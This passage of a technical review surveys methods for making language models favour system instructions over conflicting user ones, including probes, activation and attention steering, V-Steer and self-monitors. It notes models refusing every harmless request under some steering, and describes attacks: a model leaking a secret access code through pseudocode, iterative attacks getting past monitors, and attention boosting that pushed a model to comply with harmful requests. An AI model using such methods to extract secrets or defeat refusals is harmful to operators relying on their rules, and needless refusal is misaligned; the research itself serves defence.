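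Shafran and Geva then restricted probes to high-capacity directions. Median steering scores rose by 17% on Llama-3.1-8B and by up to 118% on other models, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently rely partly on directions that later layers hardly use.

Other work has also found a gap between reading and steering. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.1-70B perfectly separated two kinds of heading, but steering along the probe's direction left an average of 1.24 tool uses, while steering along the difference in means left 0.24. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no relationship between how far apart a vector placed the examples and how well it steered.

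### Steering Llama towards the system message

Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". Swapping which constraint is in the system message gives eight conditions, each with 96 samples. They added a steering vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the residual stream after a chosen layer.

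Their best v came from four logistic-regression probes at layer 12, one for each conflict. They averaged the four directions and rescaled the result to length 1.

A program that checks only for a format may count prose garbled by strong steering as obedient. In one setting, the system appeared to win 27.6% of the time although 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops. The researchers therefore used rules to label each reply's quality and counted only the genuine ones:

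genuine compliance = genuine replies that follow the system / all genuine replies

| Direction added at layer 12 | Genuine compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Any one of the four probes, α = 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four, α = 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four, α = 7 | 0.530 |
| Scaled difference in means | 0.156 |

The scaled difference separated the two outcomes best on these four conflicts, but it steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition. Averaging probably helps because each probe picks up features of its own conflict, and these features partly cancel. That can't be the whole explanation, since a single probe trained on all conflicts together pointed in nearly the same direction as the average but had less effect. The researchers did not steer with the plain difference in means, which worked far better than a probe in the tool-use experiment.

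The filter prevents gibberish from counting as success, but it also removes broken replies from the denominator. If only 400 of 768 replies were genuine and 212 of those followed the system instruction, the score would be 0.53, although only 28% of all replies followed it. The filter also misses subtler damage. In one example, the system instruction was to use the present tense, but the steered model wrote in the future tense, telling a user who wanted to save money that they "will not be able to" do various things. The checker counted the reply as compliant because it contained no past tense.

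The results for the eight cells, at the strength that gave 0.530, show what the vector does when the contents are swapped:

| Conflict | Compliance with one assignment | Compliance with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | system wants bullets: 0.97 | system wants numbers: above 0.65 |
| Opening word | system wants "Greetings": 0.67 | system wants "Hello": above 0.65 |
| Format | system wants plain text: 0.85 | system wants JSON: near zero |
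| Tense | system wants present: 0.95 | system wants past: near zero |

For lists and opening words, the vector shifted the outcome toward the system instruction under both assignments, which a fixed preference for one format can't explain. For format and tense, it did so only when the system instruction was to use plain text or the present tense. In those two conflicts, its effect is hard to distinguish from that of a vector for plain, present-tense prose. The model may also have been too unresponsive to the vector in the other cases. If it gives an opening brace almost no probability, for example, a push of this size may not be enough to start a JSON reply.

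A simple average of the eight cells would be at least 0.59. The pooled score is 0.530, so the filter must have discarded a larger share of replies in the six cells where steering worked than in the two where it failed.

The researchers fitted and tested the vector on the same four conflicts, so its effect on new ones is unknown. They also report no control using a random direction, although the weak results from single probes at the same layer suggest that an arbitrary vector of the same size would not have worked as well.

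### A vector that ignores who asked

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), an earlier study of the same model, gave a less encouraging result. It expanded the *Control Illusion* benchmark to 120,000 prompts and trained probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would obey the constraint that should win, the opposing one or neither. Probe performance rose steeply in the early layers and levelled off around layer 10, with AUC above 0.89. Zeng concluded that the model forms its decision early.

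That AUC is inflated because Zeng pooled all three outcomes to compute it and the outcomes were unevenly distributed. If they split 80%, 15% and 5%, always predicting those probabilities regardless of the prompt would score about 0.88. Zeng also reports no baseline for the constraints themselves. The rise across layers is still informative because the distribution of outcomes can't explain it, but the rise may partly reflect the model processing each constraint's content.

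The probes for system–user conflicts pointed in a different direction from those for social cues, such as a majority of experts against a minority. The probes for three kinds of social cue resembled one another. Llama follows social cues much more reliably than the system role, so Zeng tried to use steering to transfer that reliability to the system role. The steering vector was the average internal state on prompts with a social majority minus the average on system–user prompts, both taken at layer 12.

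Zeng tested the steering vector on a few pairs of prompts in which the system and user instructions were swapped. In one pair, the system instruction was to use the word "like" at least ten times, and the user instruction was to use it fewer than twice. Strong steering produced 20 uses, which obeyed the system. When the instructions were swapped, the same steering produced 339 uses, which obeyed the user. In another pair, the vector made answers shorter whether the request for brevity came from the system or the user. Random vectors with the same norm also shortened answers in one of the two versions.

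Zeng interprets the vector as strengthening instruction following regardless of role. The examples don't establish even that, since the 339 uses came from a loop of near-identical phrases, which a quality filter would probably have discarded. The problem may be how the vector was constructed. It is the difference between two kinds of prompt, which differ in wording and message structure, whereas Balp-Straffon and colleagues derived their vector from differences in which side won the conflict.

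### Steering with the order swapped

Neither study changed the order of the messages while probing or steering. Both swapped the messages' contents, but the system's constraint came first in every system–user conflict. The labels "the system won" and "the first instruction won" therefore apply to exactly the same cases, so a vector fitted to one is also fitted to the other.

The only study here that steered with the order swapped is the one by Razmara and colleagues, where the two files have equal rank. Order often decided which file took over. The first file won 74% of takeovers on Llama-3.1-8B, but 24% on Qwen2.5-7B. To build a steering vector, the researchers averaged the internal states before replies in which the first file won and subtracted the average for replies in which the second won, using 15 of the 16 jobs. They then tested it on the remaining job, always pushing towards the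 file that had lost:

| Model | Winner flipped | Flipped by a random vector of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 0% |

This is good evidence that small models have a steerable signal linked to an instruction's place in the prompt and not only to its content, because the vector worked on jobs it was not built from and the contents appeared in both orders. This result explains little about rank, since neither file outranked the other. Steering rarely made the model combine the two files, even where their rules were compatible.

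Balp-Straffon and colleagues' vector might be a signal of the same kind. A simple check is to add the vector in their condition D, where both constraints are in a single user message, with the constraints in either order. If the model shifts towards whichever constraint comes first, the vector promotes early text rather than the system message.

The table applies the five tests from the start of the report to the three studies:

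| Test | *How Language Models Choose Sides* | Zeng | Razmara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable beyond surface features | Partly; the baseline is weak | Unknown; no baseline | Not shown for new pairs |
| Changes behaviour | Yes, without a random control | Yes, but so did random vectors | Yes, far more than random vectors |
| Favours the entitled source | In two of four conflicts | No | Does not apply; equal rank |
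| Survives a changed layout | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, for order |
| Cost to other abilities | Repetition at high strength; ordinary chats not tested | Garbled text at high strength | Broken text at high strength on one model |

### Which stage fails in reasoning models

A probe for the winner can't show why an instruction lost. Kariyappa and Suh tried to find out in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They divide the process into three stages:

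1. Instruction identification: the reasoning has to mention the relevant instructions correctly.
2. Conflict resolution: it has to work out which instruction takes precedence.
3. Response realisation: the final reply has to carry out that decision.

A program first checks whether the reply obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. For each failure, a judge model receives the two conflicting messages, their correct ranking, the written reasoning and the reply. It answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, and the diagnosis is the first stage that went wrong. A separate check removes cases where the program failed the reply for something the visible instruction did not clearly require.

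The test conversations began with the system's rule and ended with the user's conflicting request, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. On rules about format and wording, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at first failed mostly at conflict resolution, but identification failures increasingly dominated as the conversation grew longer. Gemma-4-31B-IT showed the same shift, with fewer failures overall. On safety rules, such as keeping a password secret, Qwen mostly resolved the conflict wrongly, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reached the right decision and then failed to carry it out.

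In one such failure, the system message contained the access code "noragrets" and an instruction not to reveal it. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model wrote in its reasoning that the reply must not contain the code, then included the code in the pseudocode.

The diagnosis depends on how the researchers classify failures. By their main definition, reasoning that mentions both instructions but misses the conflict between them is a failure of conflict resolution. The scoring procedure in their appendix counts it as a failure of identification, which could exaggerate the shift towards identification failures in long conversations. Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what a model represents, so an instruction missing from it may still be available inside the model. Nobody has combined this diagnosis with probes to check.

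### Repairs that use the model's own judgement

Since the models could recognise conflicts when asked, Kariyappa and Suh used them to monitor their own prompts and replies. An input monitor is a second copy of the model that runs alongside the main one and checks the prompt for conflicts. If it finds one, the software discards the reply in progress, adds a specific warning after the user's message and starts again. An output monitor checks whether a completed draft breaks a higher-ranking rule and, if so, has the model rewrite it.

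On conflicts over format and wording, the output monitor reduced failures by 81 to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The input monitor helped somewhat less, and it can't catch a model that reasons correctly and then breaks the rule. The input monitor added 17% to Gemma's median response time, compared with 48% for the output monitor. Both monitors barely affected Gemma on requests without a conflict, but Claude's output monitor raised unnecessary warnings on 21% of harmless safety prompts.

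These repairs add text, so part of their effect may come from where that text is placed. The warning comes after the user's request, where a model that favours recent text would give it extra weight. A fixed reminder to respect the hierarchy, placed in the same spot, cut failures sharply. The input monitor's specific warnings cut them further, so naming the conflict helps more than a late reminder alone.

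Detecting a conflict did not always stop an attack. When another model kept rewriting its attacks in response to failures, the input monitor reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45% and the output monitor by 30%. The input monitor had flagged almost all the attacks that still succeeded, and in those cases the model broke the rule despite an explicit warning in its prompt.

Training can target the gap between recognising an instruction and acting on it. For *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues built 9,544 examples containing two messages, each with an instruction to transform the other. The system might ask the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system's message. Either task can appear in either role, so the model can't learn the shortcut of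 favouring one kind of task, which Wang and colleagues had found in their fine-tuned models.

The researchers measured performance under conflict as a percentage of performance without conflict. Averaged over four benchmarks not used in training, this percentage rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than 2 points. But the system message normally comes first in these training examples too, and measuring how much of the gain depends on order would require a test with the system's rule last.

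## Raising attention to instruction tokens

Attention steering selects the tokens of one instruction and makes attention heads give them more weight. It is narrower than adding a vector to the residual stream, which affects everything the model computes afterwards.

Let p be the share of a head's attention that goes to the instruction. The method multiplies the weight of each instruction token by m, then divides all the weights by their new total so that they add up to 1 again:

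new share = mp / (1 + (m − 1)p)

If an instruction holds 10% of the attention, multiplying its weights by 5 and renormalizing raises its share to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. Adding log m to the instruction's scores before the softmax has the same effect as multiplying its weights by m and renormalizing, because exp(s + log m) = m × exp(s). For m = 5, that means adding 1.61.

The extra weight comes from all other tokens in proportion to their original weight. If an attention sink held 80% in this example and the rest of the prompt, including the user's request, held 10%, the sink drops to 57% and the rest to 7%. Most of the extra weight comes from the sink, but the user's request still loses more than a quarter of its weight.

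### Three ways to set the strength

The first general method of this kind was PASTA, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*. It multiplies the attention weights of all tokens outside the chosen text by 0.01. After renormalising, this has the same effect as multiplying the weights of the chosen text by 100. Because this is so strong, PASTA applies it only to selected heads. The researchers steered each head alone on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, ranked the heads by performance on each task, and kept those near the top of all four rankings.

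*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, which applies to all heads and so needs no search for which ones to change. It sets a target share of attention for the instruction, usually 10%. Wherever the instruction's share p is below the target, SpotLight multiplies the attention weights on the instruction's tokens by the target divided by p. It then renormalises all the weights, which leaves the instruction's final share slightly under the target.

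InstABoost also changes all heads, but it applies the same multiplier everywhere. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) used validation examples to choose a multiplier between 1 and 20.

| Method | Heads changed | Strength | What needs tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Selected, typically 50 to 150 | Multiplier of 100 | The set of heads, for each model |
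| SpotLight | All | Enough to approach a target share | The target |
| InstABoost | All | One fixed multiplier | The multiplier |

The methods treat heads very differently depending on how much they already attend to the instruction. The next table applies the formula to four heads:

| Share before | PASTA, if it selects the head | SpotLight, target 10% | InstABoost, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 9% | 0.5% |
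| 2% | 67% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 92% | 10% | 36% |
| 40% | 99% | 40% | 77% |

SpotLight most affects the attention heads that give little attention to the instruction, though these heads may be doing something unrelated, such as tracking the previous word. InstABoost barely changes those heads and instead strengthens attention to the instruction in heads that already attend to it.

### Gains and costs

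Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, two early models. The tasks were to answer in JSON, replace "he" and "she" with "they", name a person's occupation from a biography, and prefer a new fact to an outdated one. On LLaMA-7B, the average score rose from 67% with plain prompting to 95% with PASTA, and on GPT-J it rose from 45% to 85%. When the researchers searched for attention heads without using the task being tested, the averages were 86% on LLaMA-7B and 78% on GPT-J.

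Steering sometimes made the content of the answers worse. With it, GPT-J produced valid JSON 92% of the time, up from 29%, but the share of replies with the correct occupation in valid JSON fell from 25% to 19%. Steering more attention heads made LLaMA-7B follow instructions more closely until fluency and accuracy began to drop. On the JSON task, steering every head was worse than not steering.

PASTA has also had mixed results on newer models. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, reran three of the tasks and changed the scoring of the pronoun task, because the original measure could reward empty replies. PASTA raised Qwen3-4B's preference for the new fact from 45% to 97%. But it lowered the pronoun score from 98% to 91% on Qwen3-14B and from 94% to 68% on Gemma3-12B, while putting asterisks around the instruction slightly raised both scores.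 PASTA also nearly tripled the time per reply on Qwen3-8B, because it needs the full table of attention weights, which fast attention software never stores. Li and colleagues avoid this slowdown by editing the keys of the chosen tokens, which changes the attention scores before the softmax.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as a minimum word count, the share of prompts for which the models followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 42% to 51% with SpotLight and to 44% with PASTA. In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by an average of 9.3% with SpotLight and 18.2% without it. SpotLight also improved question answering, but there the researchers highlighted the two supporting facts for each question, which a real application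 would first have to find.

The SpotLight refusal tests measured over-steering. A system prompt listed forbidden topics, and the model had to refuse requests about them but answer harmless requests that sounded similar. SpotLight increased correct refusals by 6.2% on average, with little change on the harmless requests. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless request in one of the two datasets. SpotLight also caused more wrong refusals when its target share of attention was higher, so a 10% target is not safe for every task.

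Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on 15 tasks, each with a short instruction in front of the user's question. The table gives average success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Instruction | Prompt only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express an emotion | 69% | 82% | 93% | 88% |
| Seek power or wealth | 86% | 89% | 79% | 93% |
| Comply with a harmful request | 0% | 0% | 3% | 59% |
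| Answer factual questions correctly | 63% | 56% | 58% | 63% |
| Avoid toxic language | 64% | 58% | 58% | 62% |

InstABoost never did much worse than the prompt alone, partly because of how it was tuned. The multipliers tried for it included 1, which leaves attention unchanged, so validation could turn the method off where it didn't help. SpotLight and PASTA had no equivalent setting, since SpotLight's lowest target was 10% and PASTA's strength was fixed.

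The result on harmful requests is also hard to interpret. The instruction was to begin with "Sure" and then answer, but a classifier scored only whether the reply was harmful. In one example, the boosted model did neither and wrote that it was a malicious actor who wanted to hack a bank. Adding a random vector to the residual stream scored 83% on the same tasks, so much of the effect may come from disrupting the model's refusals rather than getting it to obey the instruction.

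SpotLight and InstABoost also had different side effects. When told to sound sad and asked "How do you define art?", the model using SpotLight with a 40% target described its own sadness and ignored the question. With InstABoost and a multiplier of 19, the model still answered it, but average fluency on the sadness task was lower than with the prompt alone (1.48 versus 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 2).

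### When boosting should help

To explain this trade-off, Guardieiro and colleagues use a simplified model of a transformer in which the prompt consists of if-then rules. At each step, attention spreads evenly over the rules whose conditions hold, and the model adds their conclusions to a list of facts. Suppose that a of these rules come from the instruction and c come from everything else. Boosting gives each instruction rule m times the weight of any other rule. For a hostile rule to erase a true fact or insert an unsupported one, its minimum strength must then rise by a factor of

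(am + c) / (a + c)

With m = 5, the factor is 3 when half of the applicable rules belong to the instruction, 1.4 when a tenth do, and 1.04 when one in a hundred does. So boosting helps most when the instruction already has a substantial share of the attention. In this theory, c also grows with every step of the reply, because each earlier state of the model counts as another competing rule. A fixed multiplier should therefore protect a rule less as the reply gets longer. Setting a target share of attention, as SpotLight does, would counteract this.

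The drawback follows from the same formula. In the theory, a user's attack and the user's actual question belong to the same group, so both lose weight by the same factor. The researchers prove that the model still applies every relevant rule as long as the weight of the non-instruction rules stays above a threshold. Below that threshold, details the reply needs can be lost, which is consistent with the answer about sadness that never mentioned art.

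In a small network trained on logic puzzles, hostile text needed more repetitions to cause errors after a boost of m ≈ 12. Accuracy without hostile text fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. This supports the theory where its assumptions roughly hold, but real prompts don't divide neatly into rules. The theory also assumes that attending to a rule always adds that rule's conclusion, and that someone has already separated the instruction from everything else.

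### Are there heads for conflicts?

PASTA steers only selected attention heads, while SpotLight succeeds by steering all of them, so their results seem to conflict on whether the choice of heads matters. Much of the difference is probably due to how strongly each method steers. PASTA would raise an instruction's share of attention from 10% to 92% in every head it changed, while SpotLight stops near 10%. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that steering only one layer often made Llama 3.1 8B worse on IFEval, whether they steered one head or all the heads in that layer. Steering one head in every layer beat the unsteered model, and steering all heads in every layer worked best.

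PASTA's search offers a way to check whether the useful heads are the same for different tasks. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads and GPT-J has 448. If the four task rankings were unrelated, some heads would still appear near the top of all four by chance:

| Model | Heads kept per task | In all four lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 300 | 25 | 8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 400 | 53 | 24 |
| LLaMA-7B | 500 | 86 | 58 |
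| GPT-J | 250 | 52 | 43 |
| GPT-J | 300 | 111 | 90 |
| GPT-J | 350 | 153 | 167 |

The overlap is clearly above chance on LLaMA-7B but close to chance on GPT-J, even though three of the four tasks used the same collection of biographies. Choosing heads separately for each task also worked better, averaging 97% against 95% on LLaMA-7B and 93% against 85% on GPT-J. These results suggest that tasks share some heads in LLaMA-7B, but that no stable set of instruction heads exists in every model.

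None of PASTA's four tasks involved conflicting system and user messages. *Don't Forget the Enjoin* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces FocalLoRA, a method for finding the attention heads that matter in such conflicts. It compares each head's attention in prompts with and without a conflict, and selects the heads that change most, called focal heads. It then fine-tunes only those heads' query and key weights, with a training objective that shifts attention towards the system message. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this changed 0.0188% of the parameters and improved compliance with system instructions by 35.52%.

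A related paper with several of the same researchers spells out one way to measure such changes. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, score each head by a weighted sum:

drift = w₁ × total change in the weights + w₂ × change in their pattern + w₃ × divergence between the distributions

The second term is one minus the cosine between the two attention tables, and the third measures how far the attention has moved between tokens. The highest-scoring heads are concentrated in layers 19 to 23 of Qwen2.5-7B and 18 to 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. Training only these layers improved compliance with the hierarchy and raised accuracy on medical questions by 5.6% in one system of cooperating agents.

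A large drift does not show that a head determines which instruction the model follows. Replacing "Answer in English" with "Answer in French" in the user's message creates a conflict with the system message, but it also changes a word. A head that responds to names of languages could score highly without comparing the two instructions. A useful control would change the user's request just as much without creating a conflict. The gains from training don't establish the head's role either, because training a head can change behaviour even if that head didn't cause the original failure.

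Studies of other kinds of conflict have found relevant heads in other layers. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training, and found heads in middle-to-late layers that favour either the prompt or the stored fact. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studied prompts containing contradictory examples, and found one group of heads in early-to-middle layers and another in late layers. These studies used different models and measures, so the layers are not directly comparable, but the results give little reason to expect one set of heads to handle every conflict.

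### Attention, influence and source

The main objection to attention steering is that a token with a high attention weight may still have little influence, because its effect also depends on its value vector.

Suppose "English" and "French" each hold 10% of a head's attention. Per unit of weight, the value at "English" adds 0.2 to the score for an English reply, and the value at "French" adds 1 to the score for a French one. Multiplying the weight of "English" by 5 gives it 36% of the attention and leaves "French" with 7%. Each now adds 0.07 to its reply's score, so the boost only makes the system's instruction equal in effect to the competing one. If the value at "English" lowered the score for an English reply, boosting its weight would lower that score further.

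The experiments partly answer this objection. Boosting attention to an instruction often makes models follow it more, so its value vectors across many heads must, on balance, help the model comply. This is causal evidence, which measuring attention alone can't provide. But it does not show that the system message lost a conflict because it received too little attention, since extra attention could also compensate for a weakness elsewhere.

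Boosting also strengthens a span's influence but doesn't make the model identify its source. The same multiplier applied to the user's "Answer in French" would strengthen that instruction instead. In Guardieiro and colleagues' harmful-request test, for example, the boosted text was an instruction to ignore safety training. Whoever applies the method chooses which text gets priority, so a successful boost doesn't show where the instruction hierarchy is inside the model. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave the effect of boosting unimportant or hostile text to future work.

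This may be acceptable in practice, since an application can identify the operator's message and raise attention to it automatically. As with source markers, though, the application has to mark exactly the right text, or it will also strengthen any instruction hidden in material included in the operator's message.

A fixed boost also applies when there is no conflict. *The Safety Operator* (2026) objects that PASTA, InstABoost and SpotLight can only strengthen an instruction, so they cannot weaken a safety rule that makes a model refuse harmless requests. The formula does allow a multiplier below 1, which would weaken the rule, but deciding when to use one requires the same judgement about the request that the model got wrong.

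### Tests with the instruction moved

Of the three methods, only SpotLight was tested with the same instruction at different positions in the prompt. Its developers tested two models with the refusal rules placed before or after the user's request. SpotLight beat plain prompting in both positions, and both models did better with the rules first. In five-turn conversations, SpotLight helped whether the instructions were given once at the start or repeated at every turn.

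PASTA's tests kept the highlighted text in the same position within each task, at the end for two tasks and earlier for the others. Guardieiro and colleagues always put the instruction first. Li and colleagues did vary position, but they tested fact retrieval rather than instruction following, placing the passage that held the answer at different points among 30 passages. Performance usually dips when the answer is in the middle, and their method could turn that dip into a peak by boosting the middle passages. PASTA mostly scored below the unsteered model in the same test.

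Because of the causal mask, the effect of boosting may depend on the order of the messages. When the system message comes first, a boost can affect the reply both directly and through the user's tokens, which can take up more of the system message's content. When the system message comes last, the user's tokens can't attend to it, so the boost has fewer ways to affect the reply. None of the three methods' tests put a system rule and a contradictory user instruction in both orders, a comparison that would show how much order matters.

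## Editing the stored values of conflicting instructions

An instruction's direct influence on the reply depends on its attention weight and its value vector. Attention steering changes the weight. V-Steer, the method introduced in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, rescales the value vectors stored in the key-value cache without changing the weight. It needs no training, but someone has to specify which text to strengthen and which to weaken.

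### Splitting up the score of the first word

V-Steer chooses where to intervene by direct logit attribution, which divides a token's score among the parts of the model that produced it. A model scores each candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of a fixed vector for that candidate, r, with the final residual stream at the last position. Since the residual stream is a running sum of block outputs, the score is a sum too (ignoring a final rescaling step). An attention head's output is in turn a sum over the tokens it attends to, so the score can be split by source token as well, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) explains. Through one head, token t contributes

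cₜ = αₜ × (r · Wvₜ)

where αₜ is the attention weight on the token, vₜ is its value vector and W is the head's output matrix. Adding up cₜ over the words of an instruction gives the instruction's contribution through that head.

Suppose the system message asks for English, the user asks for French, and the model's most likely first word is "Je". If each instruction is a single token with an attention weight of 0.1, a map of attention weights would show the two as equal. But if r · Wv is −1 for the system's instruction and 6 for the user's, the system's instruction lowers the score of "Je" by 0.1 and the user's raises it by 0.6.

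Zeng had already applied this split to Llama-3.1-8B in 2025, adding up the contributions of all heads. The system's constraint contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts. When both constraints came from the user and one had a social majority behind it, the majority's constraint contributed at least as much as the other in 71%. These figures match the model's behaviour partly because Zeng scored the word that the model was about to write. When the model is about to follow the user's constraint, the user's text will usually have contributed more to that word.

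### The procedure

V-Steer turns this measurement into an edit:

1. It runs the model over the prompt once, which fills the key-value cache, and notes the most likely first token of the reply.
2. For every head, it calculates how much the higher-ranked and the lower-ranked instruction each contribute to that token's score.
3. It selects the heads in which the lower-ranked instruction contributes more, by at least a small margin.
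4. In those heads, it multiplies the stored values of the higher-ranked instruction by 3.5 and those of the lower-ranked one by 0.25.
5. The model writes its reply from the edited cache.

The head in the example qualifies, because 0.6 is more than −0.1. After the edit, the system's instruction lowers the score of "Je" by 0.35 and the user's raises it by 0.15. Their combined effect is now to lower the score by 0.2, whereas before the edit they raised it by 0.5. The researchers chose the two multipliers on 30 invented conflicts that appear in neither of their benchmarks.

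In the Llama and Qwen models tested, several heads share each stored value, and V-Steer edits a value if any of its heads qualifies. In Llama-3.1-8B, four heads share each value. If 30% of the heads qualified independently, V-Steer would edit 76% of the stored values, so the edit may be much less selective than step 3 suggests.

The timing also limits what the edit can do. By step 4, the user's tokens have already received all the information they will get from the system message, and information about the request for French may have spread to other tokens, such as the end marker. V-Steer does not edit those copies. If it still works, the reply must draw much of its information directly from the words of the instructions.

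### What changes when the softmax is left out

Value vectors, unlike attention weights, don't have to add up to a fixed total. The next table compares applying the multipliers 3.5 and 0.25 to a head's values with applying them to its attention weights. For the value edit, it gives the effective weight, which is the attention weight times the multiplier.

| Text | Original weight | After value edit | After attention edit |
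|---|---|---|---|
| System instruction | 0.10 | 0.350 | 0.298 |
| User instruction | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Rest of the prompt | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.170 |
| Attention sink | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.511 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.175 | 1.000 |

The attention edit reduces this head's weight on the rest of the prompt by 15%, including any details the reply needs, while the value edit leaves that weight unchanged.

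The difference affects only the length of the head's output, though, not its direction, because every number in the last column is the one to its left divided by 1.175. The value edit avoids shrinking the head's whole output, but it can make that output too large. For example, a head that gave 40% of its attention to the system's instruction and 5% to the user's would end up with a total effective weight of 1.96.

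In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) scale the stored keys of an instruction. This changes its attention scores, and the softmax then brings the total of the attention weights back to 1, which they count as an advantage. In their experiments, this worked better than scaling values. Their tests measured how well a model follows instructions, not which of two conflicting instructions it follows, so they don't directly contradict V-Steer's results.

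Their method also has a safeguard that V-Steer lacks. At each step, it checks how much probability the original model gives to the steered model's most likely next token. If that probability is too low, the method steers fewer layers and tries again. This protects the quality of the text, but it would be a problem in a real conflict between instructions. If the original model gives "Je" a probability of 95%, it may give every English opening a very low probability, and the safeguard would then block the change that the instruction hierarchy requires.

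Rotary encoding gives another reason to edit values rather than keys. It rotates keys according to their position IDs but leaves values unchanged. Adding the same vector to stored keys at positions 5 and 500 would therefore have different effects, so *Knowledge Packs* (2026) adds steering vectors only to cached values. Multiplying a key by a single number avoids this problem because it changes the key's length but not its angle. However, it also multiplies the attention score, so scaling up a key strengthens a token whose score is positive and weakens one whose score is negative.

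### Results on two-way conflicts

The main tests use the system–user conflicts from *Control Illusion*. The table gives the share of replies that obeyed the system message's constraint. The last column, from Geng and colleagues, shows how often the unsteered model met a constraint when it was the only one. In the "task repeated" prompts, both messages also describe the task.

| Model and prompt | Conflict, no steering | Conflict, V-Steer | Single constraint |
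|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 83.5% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, task repeated | 6.6% | 85.6% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 74.2% | 86.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% | 83.2% | 89.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, task repeated | 4.9% | 92.0% | 89.9% |

Each constraint appears in the system message half the time, so a model that always preferred the same constraint of each pair could score at most 50%. V-Steer scores well above that in every row. The steering vectors added to the residual stream did far worse on this point, with the best of them favouring the system message's constraint under both assignments in only two of four conflicts.

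In three of the five rows, the steered model with conflicting instructions does better than the unsteered model without a conflict. V-Steer must therefore be making the model follow the chosen constraint more strictly than it normally would, as well as cancelling the rival instruction.

V-Steer chooses heads by one output token, but the results suggest that this limits it less than one would expect. "Je" shows that a reply will be in French, whereas the first word of a blog post is little guide to whether it will have ten sentences or four. Four of the six types of conflict concern length or keywords, yet V-Steer scored 83.5% overall on Llama-3.1-8B. Even if it resolved every language and capitalisation conflict correctly, it would have needed about 75% on the other four types to reach that score.

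V-Steer's advantage over prompting is smaller than the paper makes it seem. The paper's prompt baseline adds the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message, which never brought obedience above 32%. Geng and colleagues found a better prompt, which names the constraints and ranks them. It reached only 37 to 52% on Llama-3.1-8B, but 76 to 80% on the 70-billion-parameter model, close to V-Steer's 83%. Both methods require knowing where the constraints are, so the internal edit adds little for the larger model on these prompts.

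Attention steering reached 58 to 79%, and V-Steer beat it in every setting. The researchers used PASTA's attention reweighting but not its search for useful heads, and applied it either to the heads that V-Steer selects or to all heads. They tuned it with the same procedure and budget as V-Steer, so the comparison is a fair test of where to intervene, though not of PASTA or SpotLight as originally designed. V-Steer has a clearer advantage in speed. Because it edits the cache only once, Llama-3.1-8B took 10.4 milliseconds per token with it and 10.3 without it, compared with 24.7 with attention steering.

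### Comparison with trained models

*IHEval* has more varied conflicts, involving conversation history and tool outputs as well as system and user messages. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B. "Prompt" is a paragraph that states the ranking of sources. The coarse version of V-Steer strengthens the whole system message and weakens all other messages, so it doesn't need to find the conflicting sentences.

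| Method | Formatting rules | Tasks | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 9.8 | 15.2 |
| V-Steer | 70.8 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| V-Steer and prompt | 67.8 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Coarse V-Steer and prompt | 67.6 | 31.8 | 75.4 |
| Training on program-checked conflicts | 54.9 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| Training on RealGuardrails | 64.9 | 51.2 | 85.5 |

V-Steer does best on formatting rules, which most resemble the *Control Illusion* conflicts. Training does clearly better on safety. Training on RealGuardrails, a dataset built around real system prompts, brought the model to 85.5, more than twice V-Steer's score. On safety tasks that try to make the model reveal a secret, V-Steer raised the score only from 11 to 19. The researchers suggest that withholding information is harder to steer than following a specific constraint. The trained models may also have learned to recognise attacks, which strengthening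 a sentence in the system message cannot teach.

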